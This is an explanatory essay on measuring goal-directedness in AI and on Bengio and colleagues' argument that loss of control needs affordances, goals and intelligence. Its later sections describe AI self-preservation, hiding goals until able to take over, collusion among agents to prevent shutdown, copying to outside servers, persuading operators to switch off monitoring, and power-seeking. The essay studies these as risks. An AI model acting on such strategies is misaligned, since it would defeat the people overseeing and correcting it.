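MacDermott and colleagues tested the measure in a simulated 4-by-10 grid with a cliff along one edge and a wind that sometimes blew the agent off course. The more random they made the agent's moves, the closer its score came to zero. The score also fell when they kept the agent's policy optimal but enlarged the target from one square to four. More policies reach a larger target, so reaching it is weaker evidence that the agent was aiming for it.

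MEG measures evidence of goal-directedness, so its score may be misleadingly low if a system steers towards something the tester didn't think to include. Including too much can also mislead, because any system that behaves predictably looks perfectly goal-directed towards its own actions. For this reason, MacDermott and colleagues say that measuring a language model's goal-directedness with respect to the text it produces would not be very insightful. Calculating MEG also requires running various policies in the system's environment, and may be intractable for large problems.

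Another limitation of MacDermott and colleagues' measure is that it doesn't fully separate goal-directedness from affordances. They prove that a system scores zero for any utility function it can't affect. Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, object with the example of a maze that contains no cheese. A mouse searching it for cheese scores zero, just like a mouse with no interest in cheese. Similarly, an AI with a dangerous goal but no affordances would score the same as an AI with no goal until it gained affordances, such as internet access.

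Xu and Rivera (2024), in *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems*, looked for a definition that is easier to compute. They asked whether a policy is close to optimal for many sparse reward functions, which give a reward in only a few situations. They too tested their definition in toy environments, and regard it as preliminary.

### Changing what the actions do

MEG is based on what a system does in the world as it is. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) instead counts a system as an agent if it would change its policy if its actions had different effects. A rock may be exactly the right size to block a pipe, but it is not an agent, because it would not change its shape if the pipe were wider. A firm that sets a price to maximise its profit is an agent, because it would set a different price if it learned that its customers had become more sensitive to price.

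Their main example is another mouse, this time on ice. It starts in the middle of three squares and chooses left or right. It moves in the chosen direction with a probability of 0.75 and otherwise slips the opposite way. The cheese is on the right with a probability of 0.9. If the mouse chooses right, its chance of getting the cheese is

0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70,

and if it chooses left, its chance is 0.30. Suppose we now change the ice so that the mouse slips the wrong way three times out of four, and let it learn this from repeated trials. Choosing left now gives the 0.70 chance. A mouse that is after the cheese will switch to left, and a mouse that turns right out of habit will not. Before the change, both mice behaved identically and would have had the same MEG score.

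A thermostat alone fails Kenton and colleagues' test for agency because it doesn't adapt. If someone rewires the heater so that it cools the room, the thermostat will keep switching it on when the room is cold. But the designers would have built the thermostat differently if they had known the heater would cool the room, so the thermostat together with the process that created it does count as an agent. Kenton and colleagues say the same about most systems trained by reinforcement learning. The policy no longer adapts once training ends and its weights are fixed, but the training process would have produced a different policy in a different environment.

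By this standard the memoryless chess network isn't an agent either. If the rules changed so that the checkmated side won, it would still deliver checkmate and so lose. It is still goal-directed under the symmetry definition, and that description is more useful to someone playing ordinary chess against it. The causal test helps show where the goal comes from. Kenton and colleagues conclude that much of the goal-directedness of simple agents often comes from the process that creates them, so a designer who wants a system without goals has good reason to concentrate on its training.

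Agents built on language models are closer to the human case. Kenton and colleagues observe that it is easy to tell people that their actions now have different consequences. An operator can do the same with a language model by writing in its input that a command that used to copy a file now deletes it. If the model then stops using the command, it has adapted without any change to its weights.

### Experiments with language models

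MEG and Bengio's score both give a low result to a system that tries hard and fails. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, wanted to separate effort from ability. They define goal-directedness as a model's propensity to use its resources and capabilities to achieve a given goal, and measure it as

GD = (actual result − random result) / (result at full capability − random result).

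A model scores 1 if it does as well as its abilities allow, even if it doesn't solve the task perfectly, and 0 if it does no better than chance.

The tasks involved simulated blocks between 5 and 10 cm high. In one task, the model had to build the highest possible tower from two blocks. It could measure any block as often as it liked, but each measurement had a random error with a standard deviation of 10% of the block's height. For an 8 cm block, the standard deviation is 0.8 cm for one measurement and 0.4 cm for the average of four.

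The researchers first tested how well a model could measure by asking it to estimate the height of one block in a separate task. They used its errors to simulate the towers it would have built if it had measured as carefully in the main task. Two blocks picked at random make a tower of 15 cm on average. If a model's measuring ability would have allowed it to reach 17 cm and it reached 16 cm, its score would be (16 − 15)/(17 − 15) = 0.5.

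Everitt and colleagues tested eight models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI in March and April 2025, using three, four and five blocks and running each task 30 times. In some of the main tasks, the models had to divide the blocks into two towers of nearly equal height. Sometimes they also had to carry out the moves themselves and cope with random distractions. Most models fell short of full goal-directedness. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest.

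The clearest sign was that every model took fewer measurements per block when measuring was part of a larger task. In one run, Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each block once, wrote that it should probably take more measurements, and started building anyway. To test whether the length of the conversation was to blame, the researchers led the Gemini models through the same steps one at a time in a single conversation. The models usually did better this way, so length was not the whole explanation.

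The models ranked similarly across the tasks, which suggests that the score reflects something fairly stable about each model. The ranking also matched most of the results of another test, in which a tower kept falling and the model could rebuild it or give up. Telling Gemini 2.0 Flash to "really go for it" improved its towers, and telling it that its answer didn't matter made them worse, but even with encouragement the model didn't perform to its full ability.

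The models in this experiment are old, so their scores are weak evidence about current agents. A more lasting limitation is that the method only measures pursuit of the goal in the prompt. A model that takes too few measurements may lack drive, or it may be following another goal from its training, such as keeping its answers short. Everitt and colleagues acknowledge this. Loss of control concerns goals that people did not choose, and a model could score low on block towers while pursuing such a goal very persistently.

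In a 2026 successor, *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues also examined the model's internals. They had GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, navigate grids ranging from 7 by 7 to 15 by 15 squares. The model saw the whole grid as text and moved one square at a time. Larger grids and more walls made its moves less accurate, while rotating or reflecting a grid made no significant difference.

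The researchers then added keys. When a locked door blocked the way, the model fetched the key and reached the goal in every run. When they removed the door, making the key useless, the model still picked it up in 17% of runs, and 75% of its mistaken moves were towards the key. Arghal and colleagues suspect that the model had learned to associate keys with progress in games, and that this association competed with the goal in the prompt. If so, the experiment shows on a small scale how training can make a model tend to pursue something nobody asked for.

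Arghal and colleagues trained a probe, a small network that reads information from a larger network's internal activity, to find out whether the model's mistakes came from a lack of goal-directedness or from a wrong picture of the grid. The probe identified the contents of a square correctly about 70% of the time. The resulting map had the model and the goal in roughly the right places, but walls were often missing. On average, 57.9% of the moves that were wrong in the real grid would have been right on this map.

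This suggests that many of the model's errors were sensible moves based on mistaken beliefs, though the figure probably overstates how many. In an open grid, two of the four possible moves often lead closer to the goal, so a wrong move will sometimes fit an inaccurate map by chance. The model also may not use the map that the probe finds. When the researchers altered the internal activity at a single layer, at the positions the probe had read, the model's moves did not change.

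### Goals in the system or in the description

Someone must propose a goal before any of these measures can test for it, which raises the question of whether the goal is really in the system. MacDermott and colleagues base their measure on the philosopher Daniel Dennett's argument that we are justified in ascribing beliefs and desires to something when this helps us predict its behaviour, an approach he called the intentional stance. On this view, it is correct to say that a chess engine wants to win, because this predicts its moves and tracing the electronics would take far too long, even if no separate part of the engine corresponds to that desire.

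Rajcic and Søgaard conclude that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively. A score measures how well a formal model fits a system, so it depends on the model as much as on the system. One of their arguments is that a goal can be described at many levels of detail. A mouse that runs to a piece of cheese may be after that piece, any cheese at all, or relief from hunger. An experimenter could replace the cheese with bread to rule out one of these possibilities, but there would always be finer distinctions to test.

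They also doubt that the measures can work for more than one agent. If two mice compete for the same cheese, the best move for each depends on what the other mouse will do, and that mouse's choice depends on what it expects the first to do. The calculation grows exponentially with the number of possible decisions. This is a serious practical objection because AI agents increasingly work among people and other agents, but it doesn't show that the mice have no goals.

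Looking inside the system may not settle the matter. Rajcic and Søgaard trained up to 1,000 small networks, each on one of two artificial tasks, and then trained a classifier to tell from a network's weights which task it had learned. The classifier did no better than chance. They take this to suggest that networks do not encode goals directly, since many different sets of weights can serve the same goal. But the weights determine everything a network does, and anyone could discover its task by running it on a few examples. The experiment therefore shows only that the information was hard to read from the raw weights.

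Arghal and colleagues had more success with their probe, but it located the goal square, whose position was already in the prompt. That knowledge is part of the model's picture of the world, and a system with the same knowledge could try to stay as far from the goal as possible. Rajcic and Søgaard also cite research in which mice learned to represent their progress through a task. An animal or a network might therefore reliably reach a goal without any internal representation of the goal for a probe to find.

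Samengo (2017), in *The role of the observer in goal-directed behavior*, takes a physics approach and describes goal-directed behaviour as behaviour that brings many possible starting states to the same final state, as when a football ends up in the goal from anywhere in the stadium. An observer has to notice this pattern among everything else that is going on, which Samengo treats as a creative task and as goal-directed behaviour itself.

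The observer's contribution doesn't make the result arbitrary. A train's speed also depends on what we measure it against, yet a sudden stop can still hurt passengers. Once someone has chosen the utility function, the variables and the environment, MEG has a single value. The causal test depends even less on the observer's choices, because the mouse either turns the other way when the ice changes or does not. Rajcic and Søgaard don't object to using the measures as tools, provided that researchers state their assumptions and use the measures in suitable settings, but they would rather study how goal-directed behaviour arises in realistic simulations with many agents.

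If Dennett is right, a designer can't make a system safe by finding and removing the part that contains its goals. The designer would have to show that no goal helps to predict the system's answers once we know the evidence it had. With the weighted classifier, a leaning towards tumours explains why it answers 0.46 when the frequency is 0.3. If a predictor's answers always matched the evidence, a goal wouldn't help to predict them, except where several answers fit equally well, as with the bank run.

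## Intelligence: knowledge and reasoning apart from any goal

A predictor whose answers always matched the evidence could know a great deal about the world without favouring any outcome in it. Whether we call it intelligent depends on the definition. Bengio and colleagues define intelligence as the ability to learn, use memory efficiently, and reason from knowledge. Fornasiere and colleagues group these as "epistemic abilities", meaning abilities related to knowledge. Neither definition specifies what a system uses its abilities for.

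An agent can have knowledge without the reasoning ability to work out all that follows from it. The rules of Go fit on one page of code, and anyone who has memorised them knows how each move changes the board. But no computer can work out perfect play from those rules, because the calculation is far too long. A champion knows the same rules as a beginner but can infer much more from them.

Bengio and colleagues treat planning as a special kind of reasoning that predicts which sequence of actions would be most successful. People usually plan in order to get something, but a chess commentator can find White's best move and then Black's best reply without caring who wins. A system without goals could plan in the same way, as long as the person asking specified what counts as success.

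### Definitions that include goals

Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, define intelligence as an agent's "ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". They reached this definition by comparing earlier ones from psychologists, many of which involve some kind of success. To turn it into a number, they add a reward signal and make it the agent's goal to collect as much reward as possible. The score of an agent π is

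Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ),

where the sum runs over every environment μ that a computer could simulate, V is the total reward the agent can expect there, and K is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes the environment. Simple environments count for more. One with a 10-bit description has a weight of 1/1,024, and one with a 20-bit description has a weight of about one in a million.

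In one of their examples, a player guesses how many of two coins will land heads and wins a dollar for each correct guess. If each coin lands heads 80% of the time, two heads come up in 64% of rounds, one in 32% and none in 4%. A player who works this out can win 64% of rounds by always guessing two, while someone who guesses at random wins a third of them. But a player who works out the bias and then deliberately picks the least likely result wins only 4%, and so earns less reward than the random guesser despite knowing more about the coins.

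A forecaster who only reported the three percentages would have no score, because they made no guesses, although anyone who read the forecast could win 64% of rounds. Like Bengio's number of bits for winning at Go, Legg and Hutter's measure combines the effects of knowledge, goals and available actions. If we used it to define the intelligence pillar, a system without goals could not be highly intelligent by definition, so a designer could not remove the goals and keep the intelligence. The three-part account therefore has to reject this definition.

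Legg and Hutter accept that intelligence without an objective might exist "in an abstract sense", but they think it would be unobservable and have no practical consequences. That is true of a system that never produces any output, but not of the forecaster, because anyone can compare its percentages with how the coins land.

A system can do well on a test of accuracy without preferring one outcome in the world to another. A tester can grade a barometer for accuracy, for example, though it has no preference about the weather. Legg and Hutter could still reply that accuracy is a forecaster's goal, which a tester could reward. Their framework allows this, since almost any test can take the form of a game with rewards. *Measuring Intelligence through Games* (2011), which builds on their measure, describes it as debatable whether intelligence requires goals.

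A definition that 52 experts signed in the 1990s is closer to the one Bengio and colleagues use. It lists abilities such as reasoning, planning, abstract thinking and learning from experience. Legg and Hutter object that nobody can say in advance which abilities a system will need, so they define intelligence by the effect of those abilities. Their definition is more general and suits comparing agents, but the list is more useful to a designer who wants the abilities without the pursuit of goals.

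Legg and Hutter also criticise a 1921 definition of intelligence as the capacity for knowledge and the knowledge possessed. They ask whether a library would be intelligent under this definition. A library would score very low on the three-part account because it stores information but can't learn or make inferences. For example, it can't combine the contents of several books to answer a question that none of them covers, as a good predictor could.

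### What the orthogonality thesis covers

The philosopher Nick Bostrom's orthogonality thesis holds that an agent of almost any intelligence could, at least in principle, have almost any final goal, meaning a goal it pursues for its own sake. *The Superintelligent Will* (Bostrom, 2012) describes intelligence and final goals as "orthogonal axes along which possible agents can freely vary". Bostrom imagines a superintelligent AI whose only final goal is to count the grains of sand on the Philippine island of Boracay.

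Bostrom uses "intelligence" to mean roughly skill at prediction, planning and choosing means to an end. He allows for a few exceptions to the orthogonality thesis. A very simple system might lack the memory for a complicated goal, and an intelligent agent with an urgent desire to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long. He also points out that the thesis concerns what is logically possible, so it doesn't imply that developers could easily give a superintelligent system the goal they wanted.

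Every agent on Bostrom's graph has some final goal, and he claims that the goal could be almost anything. The orthogonality thesis therefore doesn't show that an intelligent system could have no goals at all. Similarly, a ship's speed and direction can vary independently, yet a ship moving at ten knots must be moving in some direction. Whether intelligence likewise requires a goal is a further question.

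The thesis mostly serves as a warning. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) explains that training a very capable system doesn't guarantee that it will have any particular final goal, such as promoting human welfare. This gives designers a reason to want a system without goals but doesn't show that they can build one.

David Hume thought that beliefs cannot move anyone to act without a desire. If he was right, a system with beliefs and no desires would have no motive to steer events. Bostrom draws some support for the orthogonality thesis from Hume, but argues that the thesis could be true even if Hume was wrong. Developers can't use Hume's theory to determine whether a trained network has picked up something that functions as a desire. People in the debate over tool AI have long disputed a separate question, whether training for high capability produces goals in practice.

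*The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) objects to any absolute separation of intelligence from values. Perception, learning and reasoning evolved because they helped organisms survive, so what an organism learns depends on what it needs. This explains well why a bat knows so much about moths, but it is a weaker argument that knowledge can serve only the purpose for which it was acquired. Customs officers, for example, could use a smugglers' chart to decide where to intercept them. And a predictor that learns from a fixed set of data has no needs of its own to determine what it learns, although the people who chose the data had purposes.

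### Competent agents contain world models

Richens, Abel and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025) prove in *General agents contain world models* that an agent able to achieve a wide enough range of goals must have learned how its environment works. They use "world model" to mean the probability of every possible next state, given each state of the environment and each action. The term now covers many things, including learned simulators and video generators (*An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents*, 2026).

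Their agent receives a goal and chooses actions. Goals may be sequences, such as reaching the kitchen and then starting the dishwasher, or alternatives, such as repairing a machine or fetching an engineer. The agent doesn't have to be perfect. If the best possible agent would achieve a goal with probability q, this one must achieve it with probability at least (1 − δ)q, where δ is its failure rate. It must meet this standard for all goals with up to n steps. Anyone who can query the agent can then estimate each probability p in the environment with an error of at most

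√(2p(1 − p) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))).

The mouse on ice moves in its chosen direction with a probability of 0.75. If it has a failure rate of 10% on goals of up to 101 steps, we can estimate this probability from its choices to within about 0.06. With a failure rate of 90%, the possible error grows to 0.19, but it falls to 0.02 if the mouse has that same failure rate on goals of up to 10,001 steps. Even an agent that often fails must therefore have an accurate world model if it can handle long enough goals.

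In the proof, the agent chooses between two bets. Suppose the mouse has to choose "right" from the middle square 100 times, returning to the middle after each attempt. It can bet that it will reach the right-hand square at most r times or more than r times, and its first move commits it to one bet. A competent mouse bets on "more than 20" when r is 20 and on "at most 95" when r is 95. If we raise r one step at a time, a perfect mouse switches bets at 75, because 75 is the median number of successes. Dividing 75 by 100 gives the probability of success, 0.75. The error arises because an imperfect mouse may switch a little early or late. We only need to see the mouse's first move for each value of r, so it never has to make the 100 attempts.

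The proof assumes that the environment has a finite number of states, that its probabilities never change, and that the agent can get from any state to any other. It also assumes that the agent sees the whole state and never chooses at random. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) removes these last two assumptions, but an agent that randomises must have a failure rate below one half. Real environments violate the remaining assumptions, since prices, laws and people change.

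Richens and colleagues also tested a simplified version of their method in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. Their trained agents failed completely at some goals, so the guarantee did not apply to them. The method still recovered the probabilities with a low average error, which shrank as the agents learned to achieve longer goals.

Agents that care only about the next step are an exception. If the mouse only wants to be on the right-hand square after its next move, it needs to know which move is more likely to get it there, but not how likely. Richens and colleagues prove that nobody could recover the probabilities from such an agent's choices, even roughly.

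### From knowledge back to goals

The theorem shows that competence requires knowledge in the form of a world model, but not that a system with a world model must have a goal. Richens and colleagues compare their method with two older ones. Planning derives behaviour from a world model and a goal. Inverse reinforcement learning derives the goal from a world model and an agent's behaviour. Their own method derives the world model from the agent's goals and behaviour. Each method needs two of the three to find the third, so a world model alone determines neither a goal nor any behaviour.

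A causal model predicts what would happen if someone intervened to change part of a system. In *Robust agents learn causal world models*, Richens and Everitt (2024) prove that an accurate causal model is enough to find good policies for any given utility function, as long as the decisions don't themselves affect the environment. The same model works equally well for a utility function and its exact opposite. A goal-directed system prefers one to the other, and that preference has to come from something other than the model.

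This supports the separation of intelligence from goals in principle, but it also shows that a knowledgeable system needs only a goal and a procedure that searches the model for good actions to become an agent. *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026), for example, trains a language model to predict how an agent's environment will respond, then uses it to improve agents, both by keeping the world model separate from the agent and by combining them in a single system.

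Richens and colleagues suggest that developers could improve safety by extracting a world model from a capable agent. That might help people check the agent's plans, but it would be an awkward way to get a system without goals, since someone would have to build the capable agent first. The theorem also doesn't show how an agent uses the knowledge in its policy, or whether it plans with that knowledge.

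### Narrow agents

The theorem implies that, under its assumptions, an agent without an accurate model of an environment cannot be reliably good at a wide range of long tasks there. This is a reason to think that limiting an agent's intelligence could make it safer. For example, a driving system that cannot predict how its operators would respond to a threat or a bribe is poorly equipped to carry out a long plan against them. However, the theorem doesn't rule out a particular harmful act, because an agent can follow a memorised procedure without understanding much.

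Bengio and colleagues discuss this option under the name of narrow agentic AI. Such a system keeps its goals and affordances, but its knowledge covers only one field. Their examples are an autonomous car and a system that operates robotic equipment for drug discovery. Narrowness need not mean weakness, since specialised programs already outperform people at chess and at predicting the structure of proteins. What these programs lack is the general knowledge that escaping human control would probably take. (Tegmark's list makes breadth of this kind a separate property.)

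Developers can make a system narrow by training it on limited data for a specific task. They can also use distillation, in which a general model produces examples from a chosen field and the narrow model trains only on those. Bengio and colleagues would choose fields that exclude persuasion and hacking. They think this could give strong assurances that even a superhuman specialist couldn't escape control by itself. However, they intend the general model to be safe and non-agentic, so their distillation plan depends on first building something like the Scientist AI.

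Narrow models also miss the benefits of breadth. Bengio and colleagues explain that the leading models are generalists because learning systems benefit greatly from exposure to many subjects, which lets them reason by analogy. The same breadth can give a model skills that nobody trained it for, which is partly why generalists are hard to vouch for. But even a narrow specialist in AI research might find a way to build a more capable version of itself, so that field also belongs on the list of exclusions.

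Several narrow agents together may have knowledge that each lacks. Suppose one agent designs drugs, another writes advertisements and a third administers computer networks. None of them alone could obtain money, acquire materials and prevent its own shutdown, but a plan that used all their skills might. Bengio and colleagues argue that if AIs could reach their goals more easily by cooperating at people's expense, it would be rational for them to do so, and nobody would have to program them to collude. They consider this a particular danger if the narrow agents have a goal of self-preservation.

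Collusion also requires knowledge that truly narrow agents may lack. A system that has learned only about roads can't work out what a drug-discovery system is trying to do, let alone propose a deal. Collusion is a more serious worry with a general language model that has been given specialist tools, because it knows about far more than its job. Something outside the specialists could also coordinate them, such as a general agent that gives each one a harmless-looking part of a larger task. An aircraft manufacturer can likewise build an airliner even though no single employee knows how. An assessment of the intelligence pillar therefore has to cover all the systems that can work together, and keeping those systems apart means restricting their affordances.

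## The argument that danger requires all three

Restricting a pillar makes a system safer only if the danger depends on that pillar. Bengio and colleagues think that it depends on all of them. They don't number their premises, but the argument runs roughly as follows:

1. An AI system escapes human control by pursuing a goal that people did not choose, despite their efforts to stop it.
2. To pursue a goal, a system must prefer some outcomes to others, so it needs goal-directedness.
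3. To bring about the outcome it prefers, it must be able to act on the world, so it needs affordances.
4. To succeed while people are trying to stop it, it must anticipate and overcome what they do, so it needs intelligence.
5. A system that lacks any one of these therefore cannot escape human control.

The conclusion follows from the premises. Almost by definition, pursuing a goal takes a preference and changing the world takes a means of acting on it. The need for intelligence is less obvious, and arises because people would resist. A strong enough wall will stop a rolling boulder, but a burglar who meets the same wall will look for a window. In a talk in November 2025, Bengio limited the claim to serious harm that an AI causes "not by mistake", when it has to deal with people who do not want to die. He wanted to avoid AI with enough agency to defeat them.

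The argument depends mostly on its first premise. If people could lose control of an AI in a way that didn't involve the AI pursuing a goal, the conclusion would not follow.

### Why an ordinary goal could lead to conflict

Few developers would give a system the goal of escaping, so the first premise needs an explanation of why an AI would resist people. The usual explanation is that it would have instrumental goals, which it pursues because they help with other goals. A robot whose only goal is to fetch coffee cannot fetch it once someone has switched it off, so it has a reason to stay on. Money, information and protection from changes to its goals would also help it, whatever its goal. Researchers call such instrumental goals convergent, because agents with very different final goals have reason to pursue them.

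Bengio and colleagues worry most about self-preservation. An AI with this goal would have to stop people from turning it off. While it was weaker than people, it would do best to hide the goal and cooperate. Bengio and colleagues expect any bargain with such an AI to last only until it can take over.

The philosopher Christian Tarsney examines the general claim in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* He defines power as the ability to bring about a wide range of outcomes, or a wide range of probabilities of outcomes. To represent ignorance about an agent's goals, he randomly draws the values the agent places on outcomes, without favouring any outcome in advance. He then asks whether the agent would choose a position with more power.

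Suppose there are three possible outcomes, A, B and C, and the agent never values two of them equally. It can enter a room where it may choose A or B, or a larger room where it may choose any of the three. If C is its favourite, which happens a third of the time, it enters the larger room. Otherwise both rooms offer its favourite and it picks one at random. The probability that it enters the larger room is

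1/3 + (2/3 × 1/2) = 2/3.

Tarsney proves that a random agent is always more likely than not to choose a position that keeps all of another's options and adds more. If the additional power improves the agent's prospects whatever its goals, as money or computing power might, the agent is almost certain to choose it. Survival is a similar case, because a surviving agent can get roughly the same result as a destroyed one by doing nothing, and it has other options as well.

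An agent may also take risks to gain power. Suppose it values its present position at 0.6, a more powerful position at 0.9, and the outcome of a failed attempt to gain power at 0. Making the attempt has a higher expected value than staying put whenever the chance of failure is below one third.

In many choices, however, neither option clearly offers more power. For example, an agent facing four possible outcomes might be able either to rule out any one of them, leaving the other three equally likely, or to raise the probability of any one to 1/2, leaving each of the others at 1/6. An agent that is happy with every outcome but one gets an expected utility of 1 by ruling out the bad outcome, and only 5/6 by raising the probability of a good one. For an agent that is happy with only one outcome, the figures are 1/3 and 1/2, so it prefers to raise a probability. We can't predict the choice without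 knowing something about the agent's goals.

Tarsney therefore concludes that the pull towards power is real but may not predict much. It predicts more about agents with a good chance of near-absolute power, because an agent that can bring about almost any outcome can achieve almost any goal. An agent surrounded by strong rivals could lose a lot by seeking power, so the pull predicts less about what it will do. Tarsney also leaves open whether the goals of actual AI systems will be anything like random, and how often one agent's gain in power is another's loss. So Premise 1 is most plausible for very capable agents whose developers have failed to give them the intended goals.

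In this analysis, goal-directedness also differs from the other two pillars because it can lead a system to expand its own affordances and intelligence, whereas a system with only affordances and intelligence has no reason to acquire a goal. Tarsney excludes agents that value every outcome equally, because such an agent has in effect no final goals and more power would be worth nothing to it. An agent with goals but few resources and little knowledge has a reason to acquire more of both.

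### Eight combinations

Although each pillar comes in degrees, it helps to begin by treating each one as simply present or absent.

| Affordances | Goals | Intelligence | Example | Could it escape human control? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | No | A weighing scale | No |
| Yes | No | No | A dam gate that opens on a timer | No, though it could flood a valley |
| No | Yes | No | A thermostat with its wires cut | No |
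| No | No | Yes | A physics simulator whose results nobody sees | No |
| Yes | Yes | No | A computer worm that copies itself across networks | Briefly, until people work out how to stop it |
| Yes | No | Yes | An accurate predictor that millions of people consult | Not by trying to, though its errors could do great harm |
| No | Yes | Yes | A superhuman planner on a computer with no outputs | No, as long as the isolation is complete |
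| Yes | Yes | Yes | A superhuman agent with money and internet access | Yes, if its goals conflict with people's |

The dam gate could kill people, but an engineer can disconnect it and the gate will do nothing to prevent this. The same is true of every system in the first four rows.

The worm is a harder case. In November 1988 Robert Morris, a graduate student at Cornell University, released a program that copied itself from computer to computer across the early internet. It spread much faster than Morris had intended and slowed thousands of machines, and for a short time nobody could stop it. But within days administrators had worked out how it got in and closed the gaps, and the worm could not find new ones. A worm that could find new gaps itself would belong in the last row.

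Natural selection can also overcome resistance, without any intelligence. The influenza virus can't reason, yet mutation and selection keep producing strains that escape people's immunity. If AI programs copied themselves with small variations, selection might favour the copies that people found hardest to remove, even if no copy planned anything. The fourth premise is easier to defend if it requires only some way of adapting to resistance, since intelligence is the most likely way but not the only one.

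The popular predictor has extensive affordances, but according to Fornasiere and colleagues, a system like this "has no reason to use those affordances in any particular direction". That is true of the predictor alone. If engineers connect its forecasts to code that keeps a power grid running, however, the combined system has a goal even though the predictor does not. The table therefore has to be applied to the whole combined system, including the scaffold.

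The sealed planner counts as safe only because the table lists affordances as either present or absent. If people read and follow its plans, it can act through those people, as an oracle can.

Having all three pillars doesn't by itself make an agent dangerous, since most adults have them too. To cause loss of control, an agent must also have goals that conflict with people's, and enough skill and reach to prevail. An AI agent in the last row could be safe if its developers had given it the right goals. Bengio and colleagues propose removing a pillar because they doubt that current training methods can reliably instill those goals.

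### How strong the claim is

In the 2025 paper, Bengio and colleagues write that an AI system "requires all three of these properties" to pose the dangers they have described. If so, removing any one property should prevent all of those dangers. But in the same passage they infer only that it would mitigate "most categories" of loss-of-control risk, and they don't say there which categories would remain.

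Proponents of this argument also say that removing any one pillar eliminates agency. This is true by definition, because they call a system agentic only if it has all three. But a definition can't show that a system without agency is harmless, just as calling a mushroom "non-poisonous" because it lacks a certain toxin wouldn't make it safe to eat.

In March 2026, Fornasiere and colleagues adopted the milder wording that removing any one pillar "substantially reduces" the risks. That could be true even if some routes to loss of control need only two pillars. It is also less useful to a designer, who needs to know how much risk is left, because a substantial reduction can still leave enough risk to require other safeguards.

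The formal argument of July 2026 has a narrower premise. In it, Bengio and colleagues argue that harms a system is very unlikely to cause by chance require coordinated action over time. One of their examples is escape from oversight, in which the system might copy itself to an outside server or persuade its operators to switch off monitoring. Another is the build-up of economic or political resources by a single actor, which could be the system itself or somebody else. For either to happen, a predictor serving as a guardrail would usually have to classify many dangerous steps as safe, and its errors would all have to help the same plan. The narrower premise makes the idea of pursuit in premise 1 more precise, but also limits the argument to harms of this kind.

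In Bengio's shorter version, which he repeated in the November 2025 talk, deliberate harm requires capability and intention. Capability combines affordances and intelligence, and intention replaces goal-directedness. Combining the first two is convenient for testing, because if a model fails to break into a server, it may lack the skill or the right tools, and testers can't always tell which from the result alone. But it also hides from designers the difference between making a system less knowledgeable and giving it fewer ways to act.

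The argument also doesn't need an "intention to harm". The scenarios in the 2025 paper don't depend on malice, since an AI could come into conflict with people just by pursuing its goals. The coffee robot can keep people away from its off switch without wanting to harm anyone. Earlier in the talk, Bengio described the worry more accurately, as AI systems that are capable and have goals "that we did not choose".

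### When a pillar is limited but not removed

A toy model shows why it matters that the pillars come in degrees. It is only an illustration, and the numbers don't measure any real system. Suppose that danger is the product of the three scores,

danger = affordances × goal-directedness × intelligence,

and that a system can cause loss of control once the product exceeds 0.2. Intelligence has no upper limit, so its score can rise above 1.

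A designer gives a strongly goal-directed system very few affordances. It scores 0.1 for affordances, 0.9 for goal-directedness and 0.9 for intelligence, so its danger is about 0.08, below the threshold of 0.2. Later, a new model with an intelligence of 3 replaces the old one behind the same interface. This raises the danger to 0.1 × 0.9 × 3 = 0.27, although nobody has loosened any restriction. With the other two scores fixed, the system becomes dangerous when its intelligence passes 0.2 / (0.1 × 0.9), or about 2.2.

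If the designer had removed affordances completely, the product of affordances, goal-directedness and intelligence would have stayed at zero, however intelligent the system became. Limiting a factor without removing it provides only a safety margin, which an increase in another factor can use up.

That margin may be smaller than it looks, because a more intelligent system can do more with the same interface. If affordances grow in proportion to intelligence, and are still 0.1 when intelligence is 0.9, the danger is 0.1 × intelligence². It then reaches the threshold at an intelligence of about 1.4. Instrumental goals could shrink the margin further, since a goal-directed system has a reason to seek more affordances.

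Multiplying the scores assumes that all three pillars are necessary, so the model can't be evidence that they are. If danger were the average of the scores, a system with no goals and 0.9 for each of the other pillars would score 0.6, three times the threshold. Whether multiplying is better than averaging depends on whether two pillars can cause loss of control without the third.

The model helps explain why the Scientist AI's design restricts both goal-directedness and affordances. Bengio and colleagues argue that this redundancy matters particularly for a property like agency, which is "not binary but comes in degrees". In the model, if affordances and goal-directedness both score 0.1, intelligence has to reach 20 before the danger reaches 0.2.

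Two partial limits don't automatically back each other up. A system with an intelligence of 3 and scores of 0.1 for both goal-directedness and affordances has a danger of 0.03. If a fault in training raises its goal-directedness to 0.9, the danger rises to 0.27. For the limit on affordances to keep the danger below 0.2 by itself, it would have to hold affordances below 0.2 / (0.9 × 3), or about 0.07. Redundancy therefore requires each limit to be strong enough to work if the other fails.

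### Harm without a goal-directed AI

The claim that all three pillars are necessary would be false if an AI without goals could cause loss of control. Such an AI could do serious harm in several ways, though most of them leave people able to correct or stop it.

Misuse is the most obvious case of danger without all three. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that someone could use a Scientist AI to design a biological weapon or to write propaganda tailored to different groups of voters. Someone could also turn it into an agent, but if a person only uses its answers, the AI needs no goal because the person has one. This doesn't refute the claim that loss of control requires all three, since the AI is doing what its user wants and the user can stop at any time.

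A more ambitious defence of the claim is that the person and the AI together have all three pillars. That is true, but it weakens the practical conclusion. Removing the AI's goals would leave the person's goals in place, so it would not make the combination safe. Protection would then have to come from restricting affordances, for instance by controlling who can use the system. Fornasiere and colleagues accept that access will need regulation, and propose using a second copy of the Scientist AI to filter out requests whose answers are likely to cause significant harm. Bengio and colleagues say that technical measures alone won't be enough, and also call for laws and international treaties.

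A predictor can also be wrong without being deceptive. In September 1983, a Soviet early-warning system reported that the United States had launched missiles. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, correctly judged that it was a false alarm. Satellites had apparently mistaken sunlight reflected from clouds for launches. The system did not have the goal of starting a war, but its error could have contributed to one. An AI predictor could make a similar mistake, and if many organisations used the same predictor, they might all make it at once.

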